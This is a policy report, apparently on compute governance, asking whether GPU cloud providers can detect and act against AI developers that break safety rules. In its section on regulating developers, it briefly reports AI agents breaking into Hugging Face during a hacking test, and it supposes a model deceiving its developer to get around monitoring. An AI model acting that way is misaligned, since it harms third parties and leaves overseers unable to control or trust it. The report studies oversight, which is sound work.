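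The neocloud also loses less if it refuses a doubtful customer before signing. It gives up the profit from one deal, and in a sold-out market it can sell the same capacity to someone else within weeks. If it discovers the problem a year later, the chips are installed, the loan is outstanding and the parent company has guaranteed it, so refusing to serve the customer could cause a default.

Neoclouds therefore have much less to lose from checking customers at the start of a contract than from checking them during it. Checks at the start help find hidden developers, but they don't help much with overseeing OpenAI, which might break a rule in the third year of its contract.

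### A neocloud that is short of cash

All of this assumes a neocloud that expects to be in business for years. In late 2026, investors weren't sure CoreWeave would last that long. The yield on some of its bonds went above 16%, and its shares lost more than 40% of their value in about a month, according to *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026). A yield that high means buyers see a real risk of not being repaid. The company has to repay about $11 billion of debt during 2027, up from the $6.2 billion it expected three months earlier. It also forecast at least $1.05 billion in interest for the fourth quarter of 2026, while its guidance implied at most $847 million in adjusted operating income. One analyst quoted by Dina called it "a structurally challenged business".

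Financial distress weakens a threatened penalty because the company may not survive long enough to pay it. The one-week suspension costs the neocloud $69 million. If ignoring the breach carries a 10% chance of a $1 billion fine, its expected cost is $100 million, so the neocloud enforces the rule. If managers think the company has only a 60% chance of surviving until the fine arrives, that expected cost falls to $60 million, and ignoring the breach becomes cheaper than the suspension.

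In the extreme case, no fine can make a neocloud enforce a rule. Suppose that suspending its largest customer would bankrupt the company. Its shareholders would lose everything if it enforced the rule, but if it didn't, they would lose everything only if it was caught. They will therefore prefer not to enforce the rule as long as the company has some chance of not being caught.

Managers may not think exactly like shareholders. They can go to prison, for example, and some will care about the danger itself. But a company under financial pressure tends to cut staff who don't bring in revenue. TD Bank held its compliance budget flat even while its profits were growing, and a neocloud that loses $709 million in a quarter has more financial reason to limit compliance spending.

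CoreWeave may be under less financial strain than its bond yields imply. It made an operating profit in the third quarter after three straight quarterly losses, and raised its forecasts for the year. Its managers say they won't issue unsecured bonds at such yields and don't need to. They expect most of the company's funding for 2027 to come from customer prepayments, loans backed by customer contracts, supplier credit and cash flow. This plan would let CoreWeave avoid borrowing at 16%, but make it more dependent on its customers' goodwill.

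A hidden developer would probably look for compute among weaker neoclouds, which have neither a $132.5 billion backlog nor customers who will pay years in advance. A front company could offer to prepay for six months at slightly above the market price. Any neocloud has less reason to check a customer who prepays, and a struggling one would also need the cash.

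## What could a neocloud do once it found a breach?

Suppose a law required developers to declare what each large cluster was for, and CoreWeave's power readings suggested that OpenAI was training a model on a cluster it had declared for inference. A neocloud in this position could ask the customer for an explanation, report the suspected breach to an authority, take away some of the chips, suspend the service or end the contract. What it is allowed to do depends heavily on the customer. CoreWeave can cut off a small customer almost at will, but it has promised OpenAI that it won't end their contract even over unlawful use.

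### What the contracts allow

Customers who sign up online accept standard terms. CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) bans illegal activity and hacking, and gives the company a right, but no duty, to investigate. CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* (2022) let the company suspend reserved machines as soon as it discovers a serious violation.

The largest customers negotiate their own terms. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025, covers bare-metal machines and is much stricter about what CoreWeave may do. CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta falls in between.

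| Response | Standard terms | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a suspicion voluntarily | Yes, if it reasonably suspects illegality | For fraud, security or technical problems | Apparently not without OpenAI's consent |
| Suspend service | Immediately, for a violation or unpaid bills | For emergency maintenance, network security, a government order or unpaid bills | For a legal order, a regulator's binding demand, unpaid bills, agreed outages or events outside its control |
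| End the contract over misuse | Yes | Yes, if Meta doesn't fix the breach in time | No |

If OpenAI uses the machines unlawfully, CoreWeave's only remedy under the contract is to make OpenAI cover the cost of resulting claims by third parties. There may be exceptions that outsiders can't see, because the public copies of both negotiated contracts leave out some passages and the individual orders, which override the main OpenAI agreement, are confidential.

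### Asking the customer

Asking the customer about the breach takes little effort, and there may be an innocent explanation. Nebius can demand documents confirming a customer's details and suspend the customer if the documents don't arrive within five days. It can also suspend service while it investigates a reasonable doubt.

Asking a customer about a suspected breach also warns it. OpenAI isn't going to disappear, so CoreWeave would lose little by asking it first, but a shell company might copy its partly trained model to another provider the evening after being asked. Banks face a similar problem, which is one reason the law forbids them to tell customers about suspicious activity reports. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI, however, requires it to notify OpenAI immediately of any cause for suspension and share what it knows, unless the law forbids doing so.

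CoreWeave also could do little to check OpenAI's answer. It has no right to look through OpenAI's data for legal problems, and it may collect only statistics about its own performance, such as uptime and capacity utilization. These statistics mustn't reveal anything confidential about OpenAI's work. Running a classifier on the power readings might break the contract unless a law required it.

Goemans and colleagues suggest that several weak signals together, such as a spike in inference and an automated warning about dangerous content, could justify inspecting selected logs. But they note that nobody has studied in depth whether such monitoring is legally and commercially feasible.

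### Telling the government

If CoreWeave volunteered its suspicions to a regulator, it would probably breach its confidentiality promise to OpenAI. That promise covers information CoreWeave obtains by "inspection or observation", which could include a power reading. The contract's cap on damages doesn't apply to breaches of confidentiality. A court might refuse to enforce the promise if it concealed a serious crime, but CoreWeave's lawyers would be unlikely to rely on that.

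A second obstacle is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts what providers of communications and remote computing can disclose. The Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act* explains that the law's scope depends on the kind of service a company provides. A neocloud that sells processing to the public probably counts as a remote computing service, although this is somewhat less certain for a privately negotiated bare-metal contract.

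The Act distinguishes the content customers store from records about their accounts. A provider generally can't voluntarily give either to the government. The government can demand both, but the legal steps it must take depend on the information it wants.

| Information | What the government usually needs |
|---|---|
| Files, code and messages | A search warrant |
| Name, address, dates of service and payment details | A subpoena |
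| More detailed account records, such as usage logs | A court order or a warrant |

The court order requires facts showing that the records matter to an ongoing criminal investigation. If breaking a safety rule led only to a civil fine, a regulator might not be able to get one. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* also describes *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Supreme Court held that such an order wasn't enough to get a person's historical phone-location records. Records of a company's chip usage are less personal, so they would probably receive less protection.

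Exceptions cover emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, customers who consent, and providers protecting their own property. CoreWeave could probably report agents that were attacking a hospital or CoreWeave's own network. An undeclared training run would be much harder to fit under any of these exceptions.

The Act is less strict about telling other companies. *Privacy*, a legal guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, notes that providers may give account records to private parties. If CoreWeave had noticed suspicious connections to Hugging Face, the Act would have made it easier to warn Hugging Face than the FBI, but the OpenAI contract would still have been an obstacle.

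This conflict came up in 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that providers report foreign customers' training runs. Lawfare explained that providers would have had 15 days to report each run, and thought this appeared to conflict with the Act. The trade association SIIA (2024) and two digital rights groups, CDT (2024) and the Global Network Initiative (*GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service*), thought so too. CDT objected even though it supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers. An agency can't override the Act with its own rule, but Congress could add an exception.

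Federal law protects banks from lawsuits when they report a customer and gives them one place to send the report, but it does neither for neoclouds.

### Who would read the report?

No American agency has both the job of overseeing domestic frontier developers and the power to order a compute provider to suspend service to one. The Bureau of Industry and Security could use a report about a Chinese customer, because it can deny licenses and add companies to the Entity List. It has little authority over how OpenAI trains a model in Texas. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has staff who test AI models and might understand the evidence better, but it works largely through voluntary agreements with developers. The FBI can investigate hacking, but an undeclared training run may not be a crime.

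California comes closer to having a suitable recipient for a neocloud's report. Its 2025 law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and members of the public can report them too, so a neocloud could in principle do the same. But the Stored Communications Act also restricts disclosures to state governments, and a suspicious power reading isn't in itself a critical safety incident. In the EU, the AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models and can demand information from them, so a report from Nebius or Nscale might at least lead the office to question the developer.

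Whoever received the report would need to be able to question the developer quickly. Power readings can suggest that a model is in training, but OpenAI's records would show which model it was and whether the training broke a rule.

### What happened with reports of child abuse images

The closest American precedent is the duty of online providers to report child sexual abuse material. Providers send their reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, through its CyberTipline, and NCMEC passes them on to police. The Stored Communications Act has an exception for these reports.

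The law doesn't make providers search for this material, partly because courts might treat companies forced to search as government agents and exclude evidence they found without a warrant. Many companies search voluntarily, mostly by comparing uploads with digital fingerprints of known images. In 2023 Meta's services made more than 30 million reports, while Apple made 267. The companies offer different services, but a gap that large also reflects how hard each one looked.

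The CyberTipline received about 36 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Much of the fall came from a change that let companies combine reports about the same viral incident. The reports have led to arrests and rescues, but researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found in 2024 that police struggled to pick out the urgent ones. Two reports could look equally serious even though only one would lead police to a child in danger. Platforms often left out useful details, and some reports concerned images that people had shared as jokes or in outrage. If nobody at the company had recorded viewing a file, police might need a warrant to open it.

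A neocloud that had to report known breaches, but not look for them, could behave like Apple and report almost nothing. A duty to look would be harder to define, because an illegal training run has no fingerprint that can be checked against a list. Neoclouds are unlikely to overwhelm a regulator with reports, since there are only a few frontier developers to report on. But the reports could still be useless if they left out basic facts, such as the number of chips, the dates, the declared purpose and what the developer said when the neocloud asked.

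### Limiting or suspending the service

A neocloud can take away part of a customer's capacity instead of cutting the customer off. In the earlier example, a customer with 20,000 H100s crossed 10^26 FLOP on day 145. If the neocloud took back half the chips on day 100, the customer would cross on day 190. The customer would also have to restart the run from its last saved copy, because the chips work together on a single job. That gives a regulator another 45 days to investigate, and the neocloud can return the chips if it was wrong about the breach.

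Nebius's terms and the Meta contract both mention limiting use, but the Meta contract allows it only for the reasons in the table. OpenAI has exclusive use of the machines it reserves, so taking away half of them would probably be as much a breach as suspending all of them.

Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as highly feasible, but a neocloud currently can't stop just one model unless it sees the customer's code or data. If a cluster runs both a dangerous new model and an old one that millions of people use, a bare-metal provider can only switch off machines and can't single out the new model.

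Suspending a training cluster mostly hurts the developer, but suspending an inference cluster also hurts everyone who depends on the model, including companies that have built products on it. Suppose a developer serves a model from four equal clusters, each running at 80% of capacity. Losing one would leave about one request in 16 unanswered, and losing two would leave more than a third unanswered. The people affected would have no contract with the neocloud and would probably get no warning. The neocloud therefore has a strong reason to stop training first and leave existing services running, if the developer runs the two on separate machines.

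If a neocloud suspended a customer by mistake, the amount it owed would depend on the contract. Under CoreWeave's standard terms, its liability can't exceed the customer's payments over the previous 12 months. Nebius has a similar limit, except for gross negligence or intentional misconduct. The Meta contract excludes liability for lost profits, the cost of replacement services and business interruption.

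CoreWeave has more to fear from wrongly suspending OpenAI. The contract caps most damages at an undisclosed amount, but the cap doesn't apply to willful misconduct, and OpenAI would presumably argue that this includes a deliberate suspension in breach of contract. OpenAI might lose that argument, because New York's highest court has read similar wording narrowly. Even the ordinary cost of replacing the capacity could be large. If OpenAI pays $4.48 billion a year and had to rent equivalent capacity for six months at prices 38% higher, the extra cost would be about $850 million.

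CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI when a regulator with authority over CoreWeave makes a legally binding demand. The agreement requires OpenAI to obey the law, and if OpenAI's own breach of the agreement is the only cause, OpenAI must keep paying. CoreWeave would then avoid, at least in theory, much of the lost revenue that makes suspension so expensive. A law that told CoreWeave to use its own judgment would fit the contract less well, because CoreWeave would have no specific order to cite.

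### Microsoft and the Israeli military

On August 6, 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Much of the data was in the Netherlands. Microsoft, whose terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, announced an outside review on August 15. On September 25 it said it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services.

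Microsoft hadn't discovered this by monitoring its cloud. An earlier review, described in May, had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft acknowledged then that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers. For the second review, it relied on its own business records, including accounts, internal documents and messages, and didn't read the unit's stored content. The records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

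So a provider can sometimes find enough evidence to act without reading a customer's files. But Microsoft needed journalists with inside sources to tell it what to look for, and then took seven weeks to act. It also had two advantages that CoreWeave lacks with OpenAI: the customer made up a tiny part of its revenue, and the terms allowed it to act.

The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. If that is right, the surveillance may have continued after Microsoft stopped supplying the service.

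### Ending the contract

Ending a contract is often slower than suspending it. Under the standard terms, CoreWeave can cancel a reserved order at the end of the month in which the violation happened, and refund the unused part. Under its own contract, Meta first gets written notice and time to fix the breach. If Meta doesn't fix it, it owes the remaining fees, minus whatever CoreWeave earns by renting or selling the machines to someone else.

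Giving a customer time to fix a breach makes sense for a late payment but less sense for an illegal training run. A customer who had 30 days and kept training until the last day could perform about another 2 × 10^25 FLOP on 20,000 H100s. It could then stop the run and keep the model.

Even when CoreWeave is entitled to end OpenAI's contract, it generally has to keep providing the service for a transition period. This protects OpenAI's users from a sudden outage and gives OpenAI time to move its work elsewhere.

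### Where the customer goes next

A customer can move a model much faster than it can replace a large cluster. A partly trained model with a trillion parameters might take about 14 terabytes, including the extra data needed to resume training. Copying it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes around three hours. The customer can then resume training as soon as it finds suitable chips.

A customer that needs only a few hundred chips may find them the same day, but one that needs 20,000 linked chips could wait months when providers are sold out, as CoreWeave was in August 2026. Building a data center usually takes longer, though xAI says it built its first 100,000-chip cluster in Memphis in 122 days, using an existing factory.

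A known developer could get around a suspension more easily, because it already rents from several companies. If CoreWeave suspended one of OpenAI's clusters, OpenAI could pause less important work at Microsoft or Oracle and continue the training run there. It would lose some capacity, but the run that worried the regulator might be delayed by only a few days. To stop the run, the regulator would need to send orders to all of OpenAI's suppliers.

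A customer can escape those orders by moving abroad. The remote-access rule closes some of these routes to Chinese developers by attaching conditions to American chips wherever they are. No comparable restriction applies to an American developer that breaks a domestic safety rule and moves to Norway or Malaysia.

Delay is still useful if somebody can use the time. A few weeks might be enough for a court to issue an order, for outside experts to test a model, or for software companies to fix flaws that the model could exploit. Delay achieves much less once the developer has finished training and copied the weights, since running the model takes far fewer machines than training it.

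When the developer is hidden, the value of the delay also depends on whether the neocloud reports the refusal. Suppose four out of five providers would reject a front company, and each takes two weeks to decide. Applying to one provider at a time, the company would need five attempts on average, or about ten weeks. It could save most of that time by applying to several at once. If no provider reported its refusal, the company would lose a few weeks and the government would learn nothing from the rejections.

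## Would another party do the job better?

A neocloud can turn away a front company, but it sees little of its largest customers' work and has strong financial reasons not to offend them. Other parties might do better. Nvidia, hyperscalers and lenders already deal with neoclouds or developers, governments can regulate developers directly, and chips could one day report how they are used.

| Party | Leverage | Information | Independence | Coverage |
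|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neocloud | Can switch off machines, if the contract allows it | How much compute, but rarely what for | Often relies on a few customers | Its own machines |
| Nvidia | Decides who gets new chips | Neoclouds' customer lists | Sells to, invests in and guarantees the same companies | Nearly all neoclouds |
| Controls in chips | Could stop a chip, in designs nobody has built yet | Location soon, computation later | Depends on who holds the keys | Mostly new chips |
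| Developer's regulator | Fines, and sometimes orders to withdraw a model | Whatever the developer must disclose | No sales to lose, but subject to politics | Known developers |
| Hyperscaler | Same as a neocloud's, on more machines | More, where it runs the software | Invests in developers and competes with them | Most rented frontier compute |
| Lender | Can refuse to finance a cluster | The customer's contract and credit | Wants the customer to keep paying | Clusters built on credit |

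### Nvidia as a private regulator

Nvidia was setting conditions for neoclouds before the remote-access rule took effect. On November 3, 2026, the Financial Times, citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that Nvidia was telling cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms. The demand applies only to new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff delivered it verbally (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report at the time.

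On November 26, CNBC cited two people in reporting that sellers of Nvidia chips were refusing to supply neoclouds that would rent any of the capacity to Chinese companies. Days later, The Information was the first to report that neoclouds must now tell Nvidia who their customers are and how much capacity each one needs before Nvidia allocates any chips. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays that report and adds that Nvidia can take chips back if the data center runs late.

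Nvidia has more leverage over neoclouds than most governments do. CoreWeave buys all its AI chips from Nvidia, and a neocloud that can't get the newest ones will soon lose business. Nvidia has this leverage in Norway and Indonesia as much as in Texas, and it can use it without a treaty.

The customer lists could also help detect a training run that a developer splits among, say, four neoclouds. No neocloud can detect this alone, but Nvidia would have all four lists. It would still need the name of each customer's ultimate parent. It would also have to avoid double counting, because a developer that wants 20,000 chips may ask four neoclouds for quotes and appear on every list as a customer for 20,000.

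Nvidia's 51% quota is less precise than the remote-access rule because it limits the Chinese share of a neocloud's business, not the amount of computing power. A neocloud with 10,000 B200s could rent 4,900 of them to a Chinese developer and still meet the quota, although those chips have nearly 15 times the computing power at which the government requires a license. A neocloud that rented all of its 300 B200s to Chinese startups would break the quota but not the government's rule. A neocloud can also meet the quota by growing. ByteDance provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, and Nscale could reduce that share to 49% without dropping ByteDance if it added enough revenue from other customers to increase its total by about half.

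Enforcement costs Nvidia money too. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that the remote-access rule could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Nvidia also has more than $170 billion at stake in the neoclouds' success, according to a headline in The Information. For comparison, Nvidia's revenue in the quarter it reported in August was $96.2 billion.

Some of Nvidia's commitments may never cost it anything. Faisal reports that Nvidia could make up to $32 billion in purchases from neoclouds, only if the neocloud finds financing, installs the machines and gets Nvidia's approval. But The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* reports that investors already worry that unproven neoclouds are taking on too much debt. Nvidia would have reason to hesitate before cutting off a neocloud whose failure would cost it billions.

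Nvidia also has financial ties to the developers. It agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion to help OpenAI lease computing infrastructure, according to The American Bazaar's *Nvidia pauses AI cloud financing deals amid control, antitrust concerns* (2026). If a provider suspended OpenAI under one of those leases and OpenAI stopped paying, Nvidia might have to pay instead. Vaughan, Pau and Liu's *Nvidia to Invest Up to $3 Billion in Blackstone-Backed Power Firm* reports that Nvidia is also buying about 20% of Lancium, the power developer behind OpenAI and Oracle's campus in Texas.

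Neoclouds have already resisted one attempt by Nvidia to choose their customers. In July 2026, Nvidia introduced a program under which it would rent any capacity that a neocloud couldn't sell, in return for a share of the revenue. This could make a neocloud more willing to drop a suspicious customer, since Nvidia would still pay for the chips. But Nvidia reportedly told some participants that they could rent only to customers it approved, and that it preferred several small AI companies to one large buyer. Some neoclouds objected, and Nvidia employees worried about antitrust law. The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had paused some of the deals. Nvidia denied this and said the program was still in place, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*.

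A neocloud that Nvidia turns down has no published rule to consult and nobody to appeal to. Faisal writes that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has always treated allocating chips as a personal decision. By contrast, a company on the government's Entity List can read the official notice and petition to be removed from the list.

Nvidia's known conditions concern China and the neocloud's ability to finish its data centers, not whether a customer is training a dangerous model. Even if Nvidia added a condition about dangerous models, it would have little control over work that developers run on chips designed by Google and Amazon.

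### Controls built into the chips

A chip that measured its own use and signed the result would make it harder for a dishonest neocloud to misreport that use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms by how close they are to deployment. Four are most relevant to what neoclouds might be asked to do.

| What the chip would do | Readiness | What the regulator would still need from the provider |
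|---|---|---|
| Prove roughly where it is | Near-term, using software | Who is renting it |
| Prove which program it ran | Needs research before regulators could rely on it | Which other machines the customer uses |
| Count its own computation | Needs research, with no working prototype | Whose computation it was |
| Slow down or stop without a valid license | Needs research, and many governments would object | Which chips a banned customer is using |

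Location verification is the closest to practical use. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply, and the server times the exchange. Suppose a chip is meant to be in Jakarta, about 900 kilometers from a server in Singapore, and its reply arrives after 12 milliseconds. Light travels 300 kilometers per millisecond and the signal has to make a round trip, so the chip is at most 1,800 kilometers away. That rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore. A slow reply proves much less, because ordinary network traffic can cause a delay.

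*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a system for checking chip locations would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The Center for AI Safety, which supports mandatory location checks, says they could locate a chip to within about 50 miles after a software update. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called such mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

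Nvidia's actions support Foster's account. It built software that estimates a chip's location from the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers (The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*). At first, Nvidia said that the location check was optional for customers and that the software was not a "kill switch" (Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*). On November 30, 2026, it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits.

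Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. On December 3, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The act would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad, but the mechanism could be an on-site audit instead of a timed signal. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the March version of the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't say they must be random, so a company warned of a visit could move incriminating hardware first.

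Knowing where chips are helps against smuggling but not against renting. INF Tech's chips seem to have been in Jakarta, where Indosat said they would be, so a location check would have found nothing wrong. Location data could still give a regulator a reasonably complete list of large clusters, their locations and the firms that run them, which it lacks today.

Counting computation would be more useful for training rules. In one proposed design, each chip has a computing allowance that shrinks as the chip works. In the earlier example, 20,000 H100s reached 10^26 FLOP in 145 days. If a regulator gave each chip an allowance of 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, all of them would stop after about 72 days, halfway through the run, unless the regulator renewed the allowance. Nobody would have to guess the customer's utilization, and the neocloud couldn't understate it.

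The extra circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100, but chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and wide deployment would take another four years. If chipmakers started now, the circuits would be widely deployed between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Regulators could use the counters in existing chips sooner, but chipmakers designed those to find faults, not to resist a customer who wants to cheat.

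Known developers might have more use for proof of which model a cluster is running. Ansari thinks that within two to three years companies could comply with a rule requiring such proof, by adapting the confidential computing that clouds already sell. A developer that had promised to withhold a model could then show that a given cluster was running an older one.

Hardware controls also require trust in whoever holds the keys. In one proposal, a chip whose license expires falls to 1% of its normal performance. If the US government issued the licenses, it could disable data centers in Jakarta or Oslo, which is why *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers the main objection to such controls political. Regulators would also still need someone to tell them who rented the chip. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that proofs from hardware work best alongside institutions that monitor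 and require reports.

### Regulating the developers themselves

The developer knows what it is training, which tests the model failed and what its agents have done recently. A regulator that questions the developer can learn things it could not learn from measuring power use. It can also ask Google DeepMind and Meta about the work they do on their own companies' chips.

| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Largest fine |
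|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Largely the same companies | Publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
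| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and document the compute used in training | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are tiny for companies of this size. If OpenAI pays CoreWeave $4.48 billion a year, as assumed earlier, a $1 million fine equals about two hours of those payments. A 3% fine on a developer with $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion, and the Commission can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

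The duty to report incidents has gaps as well. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if the deception substantially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test and injured nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report the break-in.

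*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on compute figures reported by developers, and that none had an independent technical way to check them. A compute provider could supply that check. Suppose a developer tells the Commission that it trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold for extra duties, but a neocloud's records show that it rented 5,000 H100s for 90 days. At 40% utilization with 16-bit numbers, those chips would have performed about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

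The developer might reply that the chips were often idle or running other experiments. The provider's record would therefore give the Commission a reason to look at the training logs but wouldn't prove a violation. The record would be stronger evidence if the developer had left the cluster out of its report.

The provider can say almost nothing about what the model can do or whether the developer tested it honestly. An employee of the developer would be a far better source, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers. If the developer is hidden, however, the provider may be the only source. SB 53 applies to a shell company that trains a large enough model, but California can't question the company without knowing it exists.

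The US government has acted against a known developer without needing a compute provider. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again on July 1, according to Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026). The order applied to specific models wherever they ran, and a bare-metal neocloud could not have enforced that.

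The drawback, which the title of Lawfare's article hints at, is that a licensing system that exists only in practice gives developers few written standards to follow, much as Nvidia's conditions do for neoclouds. The Information also reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use export controls if AI labs don't cooperate with the government. A government doesn't depend on Anthropic's rent, but it may want things from a developer that have nothing to do with safety. A neocloud's records could help by giving a court some independent evidence of what the developer had done.

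### Hyperscalers

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle supply most of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic rent, so a duty on these four companies would cover much more frontier work than the same duty on neoclouds. The four also have large legal and security departments. When they run a developer's models on their own platforms for other customers, they see more than a bare-metal neocloud does.

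They could also afford the penalties. A fine of several billion dollars would hurt Microsoft's results for a quarter but wouldn't bankrupt it. Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel* (2026) puts the expected 2026 spending of the four companies and Meta at roughly $800 billion. Even so, they are under some financial strain. TechSpot reports that Google had its first quarter of negative free cash flow and raised $50 billion in equity, and that Microsoft has signed $329 billion in leases that haven't started yet. Microsoft will need large customers to fill those buildings.

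The bigger problem is that hyperscalers own parts of the companies they would be checking. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested billions in Anthropic. Suppose a hyperscaler owned 10% of a developer worth $1 trillion, and news of a suspension cut the developer's value by 5%. The hyperscaler would lose $5 billion on its shares, on top of any lost rent. CoreWeave has no comparable stake in OpenAI.

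A hyperscaler may also have the opposite temptation, to treat a customer too harshly because it is a competitor. Google sells computing to Anthropic, owns part of the company, and competes with it through DeepMind. If Google suspended Anthropic over a suspicious power reading a month before both companies were due to release new models, Anthropic could reasonably wonder whether Google had acted to delay a competitor. A rule that let Google act only on a regulator's order would reduce that suspicion, but it would also waste some of Google's expertise. Google would also have a conflict of interest when checking DeepMind, which it owns.

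Microsoft did cut off some services to Unit 8200, but that was a minor customer, and Microsoft owned no part of it.

### Lenders

Lenders become involved before the chips arrive. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* explains that they won't finance a new neocloud's cluster without either a customer's contract or a guarantee from a hyperscaler with a strong credit rating. A lender can therefore ask who the customer is while it's still easy to refuse, and a cluster without financing usually doesn't get built. If the lender is a bank, it is also supervised by examiners and has staff trained to check customers. Many lenders to neoclouds are investment funds, which have less supervision and fewer trained staff.

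But lenders ask about repayment. If Microsoft guarantees the loan, the lender can rely on Microsoft's credit and has little reason to find out which developer will use the machines. The same applies to debt backed by Nvidia, which has helped arrange $500 billion in financing for its customers. Axios describes a plan for Wall Street to underwrite data center debt that Nvidia partly backs.

A lender also can't see the work once it starts, so its advantage is limited to new clusters. A shell company would struggle to persuade a bank to finance 20,000 chips based on the company's promise to pay. But the company could rent 500 chips that a neocloud had already financed for someone else, possibly without any lender reviewing the order.

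## What would make a neocloud report on the customers that finance it?

A regulator that questions developers directly still needs someone else's records to check their answers. A neocloud has such records, but it has a reason to understate the numbers if its customer would prefer that. Auditors and credit rating agencies have a similar problem, because the companies they judge also pay them. Researchers tested a solution to one case of this problem in a randomized trial.

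### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, heavily polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times, measured pollutants in the smoke and wastewater, and sent the results to the state regulator. Under the rules, an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit that typically cost around 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

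Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took all 473 factories subject to these audits in two regions and randomly moved about half of them to a new system for two years. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory couldn't choose another.
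2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of payment from the factory.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

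Late in the trial, engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of factories still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of those factories were above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

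The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the drop wasn't due to better auditors.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28%. It came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because honest reports changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator seldom threatened to close a factory that was slightly over the limit, but it ordered or threatened closure in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

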